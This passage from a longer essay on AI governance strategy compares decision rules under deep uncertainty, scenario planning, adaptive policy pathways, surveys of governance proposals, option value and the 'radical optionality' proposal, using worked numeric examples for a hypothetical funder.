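The funder might instead want to avoid a large regret, which is how much worse a choice does in a scenario than the best choice for that scenario. Verification and security is again the best choice, because its largest regret is smaller than that of any other option.

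| | Hard, much time | Hard, little time | Easy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 0 | 5 | 55 | 55 |
| Automated alignment research | 40 | 25 | 0 | 40 |
| Verification and security | 25 | 0 | 35 | 35 |

"Robust" can also mean good enough in as many scenarios as possible. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, call this "robust satisficing". A decision-maker first decides what outcome is good enough, then looks for the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances. If the standard is 50 points, verification and security passes in two scenarios and the others pass in one each. At 40, all three pass in two scenarios, and at 70, verification and security passes in none.

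In AI strategy, people often call a goal robust because it is useful to many rival plans, such as preventing the theft of dangerous models. Judging robustness this way takes only a list of plans, with no scores. But it shows how widely the plans agree on a goal rather than how valuable the goal is, so a step that helps every plan a little could count as robust and still be a poor use of money.

"Robust" therefore names a decision rule as well as a fact. The table shows that verification and security never scores below 35, but caring more about that than about the 95 points automated research might achieve is a choice. Verification and security has 8 points less expected value than the best option at the first set of odds, and 10 points less at the second. It can have the highest expected value only if hard alignment with little time is at least 29 percent likely. A funder who chooses it for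 its worst case is acting as if that scenario deserved more weight than it has in either set of odds.

The rules also have odd consequences. A funder who looks only at the worst case would prefer a waystation that scored 36 in every scenario to verification and security, even though that waystation would score 19 points lower in one scenario, 24 lower in another and only one point higher in the third. A funder who minimizes the largest regret can be influenced by options that nobody would choose. Suppose the funder adds racing ahead to the list, with scores of 0, 0 and 110, because people would get the benefits of AI sooner if alignment were easy. The funder rejects racing because it has the largest regret. But adding it to the list raises the largest regret for verification and security from 35 to 50, so the funder now chooses automated research, which stays at 40.

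Small errors in the scores can also change which waystation ranks best. If verification and security scored 29 instead of 35 when time is short, the treaty would have the best worst case. If verification and security scored 54 instead of 60 when alignment is easy, automated research would have the smallest regret. Real scores would be guesses, so a choice that holds up across scenarios could still change if the scores are slightly wrong.

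### Building the scenarios

The choice of scenarios matters as much as the scores. In scenario planning, people first pick the uncertain facts that matter most to the decision and give each a few possible values. They then combine these values into scenarios and judge every strategy in each one. Convergence Analysis recommends this method for AI because forecasts have been poor. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance, though they did better on another set of AI questions. In a later tournament on existential risks, skilled forecasters and experts debated for months without converging on the risk from AI.

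The simplest set of scenarios varies one fact. The economist Anton Korinek considered three scenarios: business as usual, human-level AI in about 20 years, and human-level AI in about five. Anthropic has planned for alignment being easy, middling or very hard. Combining the two lists gives nine scenarios, still few enough to work through by hand.

The number of scenarios grows quickly as facts are added. In a study of European competition law that Convergence Analysis reviews, Hua and Belfield used four facts with three values each and one with six, which makes 486 combinations (3⁴ × 6). They therefore judged the facts mostly one at a time, which saves work but misses how the facts interact. For example, if alignment is easy, people might prefer powerful AI to arrive sooner, even though a later arrival and easy alignment each look preferable when judged separately.

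Kilian and colleagues listed 14 variables with a total of 47 possible values, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. They asked experts to forecast each variable and used a computer to find four groups of forecasts that fit together. Four scenarios are manageable, but they are only as good as the experts' forecasts, and scenario planning was meant to avoid relying on forecasts.

A few well-chosen scenarios can still reveal that a plan depends on one future. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, starts from two questions: whether AI research automates itself and speeds up or reaches a plateau, and whether one actor or many control the most advanced systems. Its five scenarios are a plateau, corporate concentration, an arms race, international diplomacy and a takeoff, and each has two endings. In one ending of the plateau scenario, cheap and limited AI spreads widely and benefits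 people. In the other, a research group breaks the safeguards on a freely available model, and hackers use the unrestricted versions that spread online to launch a wave of attacks. A planner who assumed that slow progress meant safety would overlook the second ending.

### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes at the RAND Corporation wanted to examine far more futures than people can write stories about. Their method, robust decision making, is for "deep uncertainty", in which people can list possible futures but can't say how likely each one is. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the method with Robalino and Lempert's 2000 study of whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for energy-efficient technology.

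1. Robalino and Lempert built a computer model in which many different people and businesses decide how much energy to use. Their decisions affect the economy and the policies they face later.
2. They chose three policies to compare: a tax, a subsidy, and both together.
3. They gave each uncertain number in the model a plausible range. A search program then picked 1,611 combinations of values to represent all the possible ones.
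4. They identified the five numbers that mattered most to the choice, varied those, and held the rest at their averages.
5. They calculated each policy's regret in every future and looked for the conditions that made it large.
6. They searched the full range of futures for counterexamples. An analyst who finds one can improve the policies and repeat the process.

Robalino and Lempert found that the combined policy could beat the tax alone if people had different preferences and either the new technology became much more productive at scale or people could learn about it by using it. They also worked out which odds would favour each policy. A government could therefore choose between the policies without agreeing on exact odds, since it only had to decide which side of a boundary the odds fell on.

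The funder's table has such a boundary. If the chance of hard alignment with little time is held at 20 percent, the treaty has the highest expected value when easy alignment is less than about 38 percent likely, and automated research does when it is more likely than that. Two funders who put the chance of easy alignment at 50 and 70 percent would therefore both choose automated research. If they put it at 20 and 50 percent, they would choose differently, and they would know to study how likely easy alignment is.

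Looking for better options is probably the most useful part of the method. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes planners who compare flood defences in this way and use the results to think of new arrangements of walls. The AI funder could similarly split the money equally between the treaty and automated research. If half the money achieved half the result, the mixture would score 60, 20 and 67.5. Its largest regret would be 27.5, smaller than that of verification and security, and its expected value would be higher at both sets of odds. The mixture would therefore be fairly robust, although neither bet is robust alone. But half the money may well achieve less than half the result, because half a treaty could be worth nothing.

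The method is harder to apply to AI than to carbon taxes, because economists have measured how people respond to energy prices but nobody has data on how governments respond to superintelligence. Thousands of simulated futures could make guesses look like evidence, but they could also show which guesses a recommendation depends on. Lempert and his colleagues say their method reduces a problem to a few key trade-offs and does not determine the best strategy.

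### Changing course when the facts change

The funder can prepare several choices and specify when to switch between them, instead of looking for one that suits every scenario. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, advise planners to form a strategic vision, commit to short-term actions, and set up a framework to guide later ones. Dutch planners have used this approach for flood protection in the Rhine delta.

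The method begins with the observation that most actions work only for a time. A dike, for example, is high enough only until the sea has risen by a certain amount, called its "tipping point". Planners estimate the tipping point of each action and list what could replace it. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019) explains that they often draw the result like a metro map, where the lines are actions and the stations are points where planners can change to another action. Finally, planners choose which facts to monitor (signposts) and the values at which they will act (triggers).

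The trigger has to come before the tipping point. Suppose a dike protects a town until the sea has risen 50 centimetres, and a new barrier takes 15 years to build. If the sea rises one centimetre a year, the town has to start building when the rise reaches 35 centimetres, or 20 centimetres if the sea rises two centimetres a year.

An AI funder could start by funding verification and security while monitoring how many planted mistakes people catch in safety research done by AI. The funder would then move money to automated research if people catch more with each new model, or to the treaty if they catch fewer. But if inspectors need two years to prepare, the trigger has to come at least two years before AI reaches the level at which governments want to stop it. Buterin's suggested trigger, unemployment above 25 percent, would probably come too late.

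AI is also harder to monitor than the sea, because a company can keep its best model secret, and a developer that knows about a trigger can keep its published results just below it. A very sensitive trigger would catch more real dangers but also cause false alarms, and people might ignore it after a few of those. Planners would therefore do better to combine several signposts, including some that developers do not control, such as data centres' electricity use. They also need the later options to still be open when a trigger is reached.

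### The case for "good enough"

Proponents of robust decision making usually advise choosing an option that does well enough across many futures. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether this is a sound rule under deep uncertainty. The main argument for it is that the policy that looks best under someone's best-guess probabilities may do very badly under other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. For example, in the funder's table, automated research has the highest expected value when the scenario probabilities are 30/20/50 and the lowest when they are 60/20/20.

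Several other decision rules for people with more than one set of odds have the opposite fault of ignoring most of the sets. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the sets to members of a committee.

| Rule | What it allows in the funder's table |
|---|---|
| Choose anything that is best on at least one set of odds | The treaty or automated research, but not verification and security, which comes second on both |
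| Choose only what is best on every set | Nothing |
| Choose whatever has the highest expected value on its own worst set | Verification and security (52, against 50 for the treaty and 45 for automated research) |

The last rule looks sensible when there are only two sets of odds, but with a hundred, one or two extremely pessimistic sets could determine the result regardless of the rest.

This explains why an option should do well on many sets of odds, but not why it should only have to be good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad defend the second claim by comparing the choice to an election. Suppose each set of odds counts as one vote for the policy that does best on it, and a carbon tax with a subsidy beats a tax alone by 60 percent to 40. Adding a second combined policy with a larger subsidy may split the 60 percent evenly between the two, so that the tax alone wins with 40. Under approval voting,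 in which each voter supports every acceptable candidate, most votes for one combined policy would be matched by votes for the other, so the tax would not win just because the vote was split. Robust satisficing works like approval voting because it favours the policy that is satisfactory on the largest share of the sets of odds.

Planners can follow the rule without accepting a bad choice if, as Mogensen and Thorstad suggest, they treat "good enough" as a test that an option has to pass and then reject any option that does worse than another in every respect. Mogensen and Thorstad also advise against defining "good enough" by regret, although researchers in the field usually do. One reason for caution, as the racing example shows, is that adding a hopeless option can change which of the others pass.

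The philosopher John Broome defends using expected value even when the evidence does not determine exact odds, as he accepts is the case with climate change. His advice to policymakers is to estimate the odds anyway and "do your best with probabilities and values". A funder who finds both sets of odds equally credible can average them, which gives 45, 20 and 35 percent. The treaty then has the highest expected value, at 56, followed by automated research at 53.25. Verification and security, the option that two versions of "robust" favoured, comes last at 52.75.

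Someone who believes in deep uncertainty will answer that the evidence doesn't justify treating the two sets as equally credible, but robust satisficing has trouble avoiding such judgements. A planner has to count scenarios to say that a policy is good enough in most of them, and counting each one once treats them as equally likely. At a standard of 70 points, the treaty and automated research each pass in one of the three scenarios. If the funder splits easy alignment into two scenarios, one with much time and one with little, and the scores stay the same, automated research passes in two of four and takes the lead only because the scenarios were divided differently.

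Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial defence. If the evidence is too vague to support exact odds, no set of odds is the true one, so weighting the sets does not mean assigning each a probability. They aren't sure how many people this will persuade. The defence also fails for scenarios, because exactly one of them will happen. Most studies count scenarios, so the objection applies to the usual form of the method, and planners who use it should state roughly how likely they think each scenario is.

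Nobody has yet been able to compare the long-run results of robust satisficing with those of ordinary expected-value planning, because robust satisficing methods are recent and the policies concern the distant future. The case for robust satisficing is strongest when the odds are very unclear and a bad outcome would be far worse than a mediocre one. Even then, a funder should calculate expected values as well, because if both methods favour the same waystation, the funder doesn't have to decide which method is better.

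### Three strategies on one grid

AI governance researchers often discuss three broad strategies. Under *cooperative development*, national and international rules give the lead to careful developers, who use their AI to protect everyone else. Under *strategic advantage*, the United States or a group of allies takes control of AI development and tries to get far ahead. A *global moratorium* stops development above some level. The next table shows which strategy looks best in each situation if all three are feasible.

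| Time until AI can replace most skilled workers | Easy alignment | Moderately hard alignment | Very hard alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development, with unusually strict oversight | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

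If alignment is very hard and time is short, it makes little difference who leads, because nobody could control the result. If alignment is easy, the main dangers are misuse and careless rivals, and a strong lead could help against both. If powerful AI is decades away, ordinary regulation and research have time to work. If it is about a year away, a moratorium may look best even if alignment is easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse.

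The assumption that all three are feasible favours the moratorium, which governments are least likely to adopt. In the funder's table, which takes feasibility into account, the treaty scores only 30 when alignment is hard and time is short. The grid also assumes that the planner otherwise has no preference among the strategies, but strategic advantage concentrates power and could provoke a war.

The nine cells are not equally likely, so being best in five of them doesn't make cooperative development robust. For anyone who expects such AI within five years, only the top row is relevant, and cooperative development doesn't appear there. A better argument for it is that governments can tighten it into a moratorium later, whereas a country that has spent years racing for superiority would struggle to regain its rivals' trust.

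### Nine visions of success

*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, compares nine visions of how the world could get through the arrival of powerful AI. According to *Visions of Victory*, BlueDot Impact's reading guide for an AI safety course, the visions differ mainly in whether companies or governments control AI and whether a few projects or many develop it.

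Delaney and colleagues rate each vision red, yellow or green for feasibility and for three dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, war, and the concentration of power in a small group. They call these ratings subjective. They then ask how desirable various policy goals would be to someone who held each vision, which tests whether a goal is robust in the sense of being useful to rival plans.

Better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable in almost all the visions. A larger American lead over China is desirable in fewer of them, because it has less value in visions that try to preserve a balance of power between countries. People who disagree about the lead may therefore do so because they expect different things from AI. Delaney and colleagues identify the pace of AI progress and its effect on world politics as two of the main questions that divide supporters of different visions.

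Planners can agree on a general goal, such as better security, and still disagree about the details. In the sabotage scenario of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, for example, security has to keep out terrorists but not rival states, so a planner relying on the threat of sabotage would want good but not perfect security. A planner aiming for a treaty might want more openness towards inspectors than one trying to protect a national lead.

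### Twenty options for Europe

CFG's *AI Preparedness* uses five AI scenarios to select specific policies for Europe. Evaluators judged how urgent, politically realistic and difficult each of more than 40 options was, and how well it would do in each scenario. They also rated their confidence in every option and picked their ten favourites. The final list has twenty options that did well across the scenarios, and CFG gave extra weight to those with high confidence and many top-ten votes. CFG marked an option as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw a serious danger in some scenario.

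The six most urgent options include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, using AI to defend critical infrastructure from hackers, and funding basic safety science. The full list of twenty also includes verification technology, which Europe could provide to rivals who do not trust each other.

This robustness concerns Europe's strategic position, not the world's safety. Another of the six options is to build data centres faster, because Europe has only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power. That could strengthen Europe in all five scenarios but also make it harder to agree on a global limit on computing power.

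CFG also warns against picking single items from the list, because the options depend on one another. A jointly governed European AI laboratory, for instance, would need the new data centres. Each option may therefore do well in every scenario only if governments adopt the others, and scoring options separately doesn't show this. Political support is also a problem. CFG rates a unified European capital market as very urgent but gives it low political tractability and high difficulty.

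### What five proposals take for granted

In *AI Governance at the Frontier* (2025), Narayanan, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology look for what has to be true for governance proposals to work, rather than which goals people want. They studied five American proposals: OpenAI's 2023 approach to frontier risk, a plan by three civil society groups, an academic paper on regulation, a congressional framework, and the failed California bill SB 1047. They asked how each proposal answered why, what and how to govern, and who should do it, then worked out the assumptions that connected the answers. They counted an assumption as shared if at least two proposals made it.

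| Assumption | Proposals that make it |
|---|---|
| Standards for managing risk are necessary | 5 of 5 |
| Developers, users and governments need to share information | 5 of 5 |
| Companies should disclose facts about AI development | 5 of 5 |
| Government has enough talent for technical tasks such as setting standards | 4 of 5 |
| Outside auditors exist and can do the work | 4 of 5 |
| People can identify and track risks before they cause harm | 4 of 5 |
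| Preventing the leak or theft of models is effective | 3 of 5 |
| Developers can shut a model down completely | 1 of 5 |

An assumption that many proposals share is a good target for investment, because making it true would help all of them. It is also a shared weakness, since a lack of competent auditors, for example, would undermine four of the five proposals. Narayanan and colleagues cite research showing that many auditors lack independence and that audit standards are often poorly defined.

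The proposals agree more on procedures than on techniques. All five call for risk standards, but fewer rely on any particular safety technique, such as watermarking AI-generated content. This is unsurprising, because people can support a "risk management framework" without agreeing on what it should contain.

The result on theft seems to conflict with the wide support for security among the nine visions, but it is weak evidence of disagreement. Narayanan and colleagues count only assumptions that a proposal makes explicitly or clearly relies on, and the other two proposals do not discuss theft. The civil society plan, for example, is mainly about consumer protection and competition. The five proposals are also a small American sample, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and cannot show what governments elsewhere would support.

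### Two surveys from 2022 and 2023

In late 2022, Rethink Priorities surveyed people on how they would feel about funding various intermediate goals. It defined an intermediate goal as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a single project. An example from global health would be developing cheaper malaria vaccines. The organisation shares a summary of the results on request.

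The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because its list of goals, which looked robust to well-informed people in 2022, was out of date within months. One of its authors later pointed out that it preceded ChatGPT and the political opportunities that followed, so the list might seem to have odd omissions.

GovAI's *New Survey* (2023) asked experts about 50 safety practices for AI companies. On average, 85.2 percent of respondents agreed that companies should follow a given practice, and 4.6 percent disagreed. Avoiding sudden jumps in capability met the most disagreement, at 16.2 percent. Each practice received about 46 ratings on average, for a total of 2,285.

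Such high agreement is weak evidence about priorities, because the experts could approve every practice without giving anything up, while a funder or government has to choose among them. The practice that drew the most opposition is also the one that would most directly slow companies down.

### How much weight the recurring goals deserve

Several goals appear in more than one of these comparisons, although the comparisons used different methods.

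| Goal | Support | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Security at AI companies | Almost all the visions in Delaney and colleagues, and three of the five proposals in Narayanan and colleagues | People may want different kinds and levels of security |
| Technical expertise in government | Four of five proposals depend on it, and CFG ranks it among its most urgent options | Governments have to compete with AI companies for staff |
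| Outside audits | Four of five proposals depend on them | Auditors often lack independence and clear standards |
| Disclosure by AI companies | All five proposals | They differ on who should receive the information |
| A larger American lead over China | Planners who rely on American superiority | Planners who want a balance of power |

The case for security and expertise is fairly good. Both are widely supported, and there are plausible reasons for that support, which matter more than the number of supporters. Stolen models undermine almost any attempt to control who develops dangerous AI, and a government without experts can't carry out a treaty, run a national project or even regulate companies.

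The numbers deserve less trust, because most of the scores come from small groups of people who work on AI policy and may share blind spots. The researchers also chose which visions, scenarios and proposals to include. If they had split one vision into three similar ones, the goals favoured under that vision would have been favoured under two more, much as splitting a column changed the result in the funder's table.

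Counting supporters also ignores how much a goal would achieve. Suppose the nine visions are equally likely to be right. One goal is worth 2 points under all of them. Another is worth 30 points under one vision and does 1 point of harm under each of the other eight. The first goal, which everybody supports, has an expected value of 2 points, and the second has an expected value of about 2.4.

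## Keeping options open

Technical expertise in government was among the best-supported goals in those comparisons, but unlike most of the others, it is an option, meaning that its value depends on someone later using it well. A regulator's new AI experts do little good until somebody acts on what they find. Better defences against hackers are a robust step, one that does well whatever happens, because they protect a hospital even if nobody makes another decision.

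### What waiting is worth

Option value is the benefit of being able to decide later, with more information. Suppose a government must choose between two rules, one for AI models and one for the companies that make them, and each is equally likely to be right. The right rule is worth 100 points and the wrong one nothing, so committing now yields 50 on average. Studying the question first subtracts 10 points but identifies the right rule 80 percent of the time, so waiting yields 70 on average (0.8 × 100 − 10). If the study were right only 60 percent of the time, waiting would yield 50, the same as committing now.

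The government may also lose its chance to act while it waits, perhaps because the companies have become too powerful to regulate. If the probability of that is *q*, waiting yields 80 × (1 − *q*) − 10, which is more than 50 only when *q* is below 25 percent. When *q* is 50 percent, waiting yields 30. The study is still useful, since waiting without it would yield only 25, but the government should commit now. *Option value*, an introduction to the concept, points out that an option can have value even when no one should delay.

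According to *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, people often argue for waiting by claiming that an action is irreversible and that they can still take it later. The argument works only if both claims are true. Suppose instead that the government could switch rules later, losing 10 points. It could choose one now, do the same study, and switch if the study favours the other, which happens half the time. If it lost its chance to act, the rule it chose first would stay in place.

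| Chance of losing the opportunity | Wait and learn | Choose now, learn, and switch if necessary | Commit now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 65 | 50 |
| 25% | 50 | 59 | 50 |
| 50% | 30 | 52.5 | 50 |

Choosing a rule that can change is better than waiting if the risk of losing the opportunity is above about 9 percent. The case for waiting therefore depends largely on how hard it is to correct an early mistake.

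### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, apply this reasoning to governments. Christoph Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, and Charlie Bullock is a senior research fellow there. They advise governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. They make four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that "transformative" AI will arrive within ten years and change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
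2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how society should handle them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably require some government oversight.
4. Building institutions that can provide this oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

A preview version of *Radical Optionality* included a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The case for building capacity doesn't require this assumption, because someone who expects a disaster has at least as much reason as an optimist to want a competent regulator. But the advice to avoid heavy regulation still partly relies on something like it. Winter and Bullock defend that advice by observing that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run.

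Their other argument for holding back is that governments are bad at predicting technology and slow to correct bad laws. For example, personal computers soon made a 1992 US law on home taping mostly obsolete. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, also worries that early mistakes could become permanent. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he suggests that governments might regulate models when they should regulate companies.

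Winter and Bullock recommend measures that they expect to cost companies very little.

| Area | What governments should do |
|---|---|
| Information | Make companies publish their safety policies and report sensitive details privately, and later require audits |
| Whistleblowers | Protect employees who report serious dangers, even if the company has broken no law |
| Sharing | Set up secure channels between agencies and with allied governments |
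| Flexible rules | Let regulators define which models a law covers, and write some rules that take effect only under stated conditions |
| Testing | Test leading models and support independent testers |
| Security | Set voluntary standards against the theft of models, perhaps as a condition of government contracts |
| Hiring | Pay more, hire faster, and keep a reserve of private experts for emergencies |
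| State laws | In the United States, leave state AI laws in place until Congress has decided what should replace them |

By their estimate, a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

The plan is "radical" because Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on it. They argue that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless would be worth taking, given how much is at stake. This is reasonable for money, since testing AI models is cheap relative to national budgets, but it works less well for political capital. They note that Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, so a bill with a 5 percent chance of helping might displace one with a much better chance.

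### Similar advice from a different forecast

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, recommend many of the same measures although they expect a very different future. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will remain under human control and spread through society about as gradually as earlier technologies did. In slides with the same title, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will happen "over decades".

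They don't think governments can choose a policy by estimating the chance of catastrophe, because there are neither similar past events nor precise models to base an estimate on. Compromise also fails when protection against one danger makes another worse. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power. They therefore favour "resilience", which means acting now to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong later. They divide the policies for it into four groups:

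- Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- Building knowledge and institutions, for example through research on risks, transparency rules, and technical expertise in government.
- Preparing defences, including early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.
- Spreading AI and the power to regulate it widely, for example through open models and competing regulators.

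Narayanan and Kapoor expect policies in the first three groups to help whatever happens. They admit that spreading AI widely could make a superintelligence harder to control, but they still cautiously recommend doing so, provided that governments are ready to change course. That condition is hard to meet for open models, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

Many resilience measures are robust steps rather than options. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan describe how people responded to computer worms with rewards for reporting software flaws, automated testing and better updates. They also recommend the screening of orders for synthetic biological material, which would make an attack harder whether or not AI helped plan it. Winter and Bullock's plan depends more on later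 decisions, because most of its measures give information or staff to a government that still has to act.

The two plans also differ on keeping AI out of the wrong hands. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions gain only a few months, since freely available models are not far behind the best ones, and conclude that defences deserve priority. A few months hardly matter if AI develops over decades, but they could matter a great deal if it develops quickly. Carl Shulman, a researcher, told 80,000 Hours that once AI can automate its own improvement, having six months instead of two for safety work could make an enormous difference.

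So the shared policies are a better guide than either plan as a whole. One critic, in *AI is not normal technology*, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast but still thinks their policy conclusions may be correct, because slowing down defences would be especially dangerous if AI is not a normal technology.

### Whether governments will learn and act in time

Waiting helps only if governments learn something in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will resolve the main disagreements about AI risk, because the two sides have different worldviews. If they are right, the study in the example would have an accuracy closer to 60 percent, the level at which waiting gains nothing. But governments can settle narrower questions, such as whether a model can break into a power company's network. Winter and Bullock's testing and reporting measures would help them do so.

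The case for delaying legislation is weak when there is little left to learn about a harm, even for someone who accepts it for superintelligence. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, observes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not apply to laws against existing problems such as deepfakes.

Timing is a more serious problem. Shulman's point gives governments a reason to save their strongest measures until late in AI development, but they can't wait until then to start hiring experts if they will have only months to act. This supports the advice to build capacity now. It gives less support to the advice to avoid heavy regulation, because institutions that take three years to build would not be ready until the end of 2029, well after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. Building capacity now while avoiding heavy regulation works best if transformative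 AI is at least five years away.

Congress may also fail to use the option. Winter and Bullock cite its slowness as a reason not to block state AI laws before federal rules exist, since Congress would be unlikely to reverse the block or fill the gap soon. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a block from a budget bill. But the same slowness is also a reason not to wait. If Congress had only a 70 percent chance of passing the right kind of law in time, waiting in the example would yield 46 points, less than committing now.

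Kapoor and Narayanan argue that even popular resilience measures make little progress because they require many agencies and lawmakers to work together. A president, by contrast, can restrict AI companies with an emergency order. As of May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency and audits. A government that neglects these measures may later use emergency powers because it has prepared nothing else.

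Somebody also has to recognise when to move beyond preparation. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation will no longer be enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, but people will disagree about when that is true. A reader of AI Frontiers, which published a shorter version of their argument, objected that many harms never produce an obvious moment for action. An AI system might rank one job applicant 47th instead of 12th and price another person's loan slightly too high, and nobody would sue over either. Winter and Bullock's best answer is rules that take effect automatically under stated conditions. As with Dutch flood planning, those conditions have to be met early enough for the response to work.

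### Who will use the new powers

The example so far assumes that whoever decides later will try to choose the right rule. The next table shows how high the chance of a worse decision-maker can be before waiting is no better than committing now.

| What a bad decision-maker would do | Waiting is better if the chance of this is below |
|---|---|
| Ignore the evidence and choose at random | 67% |
| Always choose the wrong rule | 25% |
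| Use the new powers to do 100 points of damage | 11% |

The same concern applies to plans that leave the biggest decisions for later, such as the long reflection. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* considers whether humanity should settle space. If future people are indifferent or malicious, they might make a worse decision than people would today, so preserving the option for them could do harm.

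Governments can choose badly without being malicious. *AI regulation is unsafe* argues that they tend to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense and have little incentive to care about the distant future. They might also be eager to use whatever powers they have. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) warns against giving policymakers a broad tool for regulating AI when a more precise one would do.

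Winter and Bullock reply that their measures mostly involve collecting information and hiring people, which gives officials little power to abuse. They propose that elected politicians oversee the agencies and that officials be banned from using AI systems that would carry out illegal orders. They left out broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them to concentrate power. As an example of the danger, they cite the US government's dispute with Anthropic, in which they say officials appear to have misused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company over a contract negotiation.

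That example weakens their confidence in political oversight, because the White House is one of the overseers they rely on. Another reader of AI Frontiers added that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates much of the technology industry, is not independent of the president. Most of the oversight would have to come from Congress and the courts.

Leaving out emergency powers also makes the option less valuable. A regulator with excellent tests could find that a new model is dangerous and still have no legal way to stop its release. Winter and Bullock want agencies to have flexible authority, but broader emergency powers would let an agency do more damage if the wrong people ran it. A narrow power to delay a particular release for a few weeks, subject to court review, might be a reasonable compromise.

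### Whether the plan suits industry

Waiting favours AI companies, which go on training models, gaining customers and shaping what people regard as normal while governments study the problem. In testimony to the Canadian parliament, published on openparliament.ca, a witness argued that private companies become the regulators when government sets no rules. An approach that requires almost nothing of AI companies now may therefore be very convenient for them. *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview with Bullock, also discusses this concern.

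Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, accepts that companies would benefit but says the public would too. If rapid progress in AI led to a sudden public demand for regulation, companies would prefer a government able to write precise rules. Winter and Bullock also argue that companies can't regulate themselves, because for-profit companies put their shareholders first and an industry group can't force a reckless member to follow its standards. They consider a treaty banning frontier AI development a bad idea and see no realistic chance of one soon. They tell supporters of such a treaty to keep campaigning for it but to support their measures too.

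This is a good defence of the measures, and companies' acceptance of them is not a reason to oppose them. It is less convincing as a defence of avoiding heavy regulation, because companies will probably have more money and influence in five years, which may make the promise to regulate later hard to keep. Supporters of a treaty can reasonably accept the new staff and tests without agreeing to wait.

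### Goals that need commitment

A government that keeps every option open cannot reach some intermediate goals. Suppose a rival country would gain 30 points if both countries kept to a pause in AI development, but lose 20 if it paused and the other country resumed. The rival should join only if it thinks the other country is more than 40 percent likely to keep to the pause, so a government that insists on being free to resume at any time may never get a pause. Similarly, chip makers have little reason to pay for monitoring devices unless they expect governments to require them.

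Kapoor and Narayanan point to the effort such commitments require. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They doubt that a similar effort would work for AI, which has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Advanced chips are a partial bottleneck, since developers need a great many of them to train the most powerful models, but restricting chips does much less to stop people from using a model that has already leaked.

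Governments can also commit to an agreement and keep some of its terms open. Winter and Bullock credit the Montreal Protocol of 1987 with reversing the damage to the ozone layer. The protocol first required countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and governments later tightened it into a complete phase-out. An AI agreement could begin the same way, with inspections and a high limit on computing power that its members review every year.

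## When planners cannot tell whether a step helps or harms

An annual review lets governments correct a bad agreement only if they can tell that it is bad. With some steps, planners don't know whether the step makes a good end state more or less likely. For example, Muehlhauser's colleagues could not agree whether faster AI progress lowers the risk. Some philosophers think the problem is much more general, and that nobody has yet shown any waystation to be better than another.

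### Crucial considerations

Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, imagines a hiker with a map and compass who is working out exactly which way to walk and how much water to carry. If the hiker then finds that the compass magnet has come loose, all this work is worthless. Bostrom calls such a discovery a "crucial consideration", an idea or fact that warrants a major change of direction rather than a small correction.

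Successive crucial considerations can reverse a plan repeatedly. One of Bostrom's examples is whether to fund nanotechnology, which builds materials and machines on the scale of molecules.

| Consideration | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology could improve medicine, manufacturing and energy. | Fund it |
| Terrorists or armies could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction. | Don't fund it |
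| Somebody will develop it anyway, and it had better be responsible people. | Fund it |
| Responsible people are already ahead, so more money only leaves less time to prepare. | Don't fund it |
| Nobody will prepare seriously until a large project starts, and a project that starts early will take longer. | Fund it as soon as possible |
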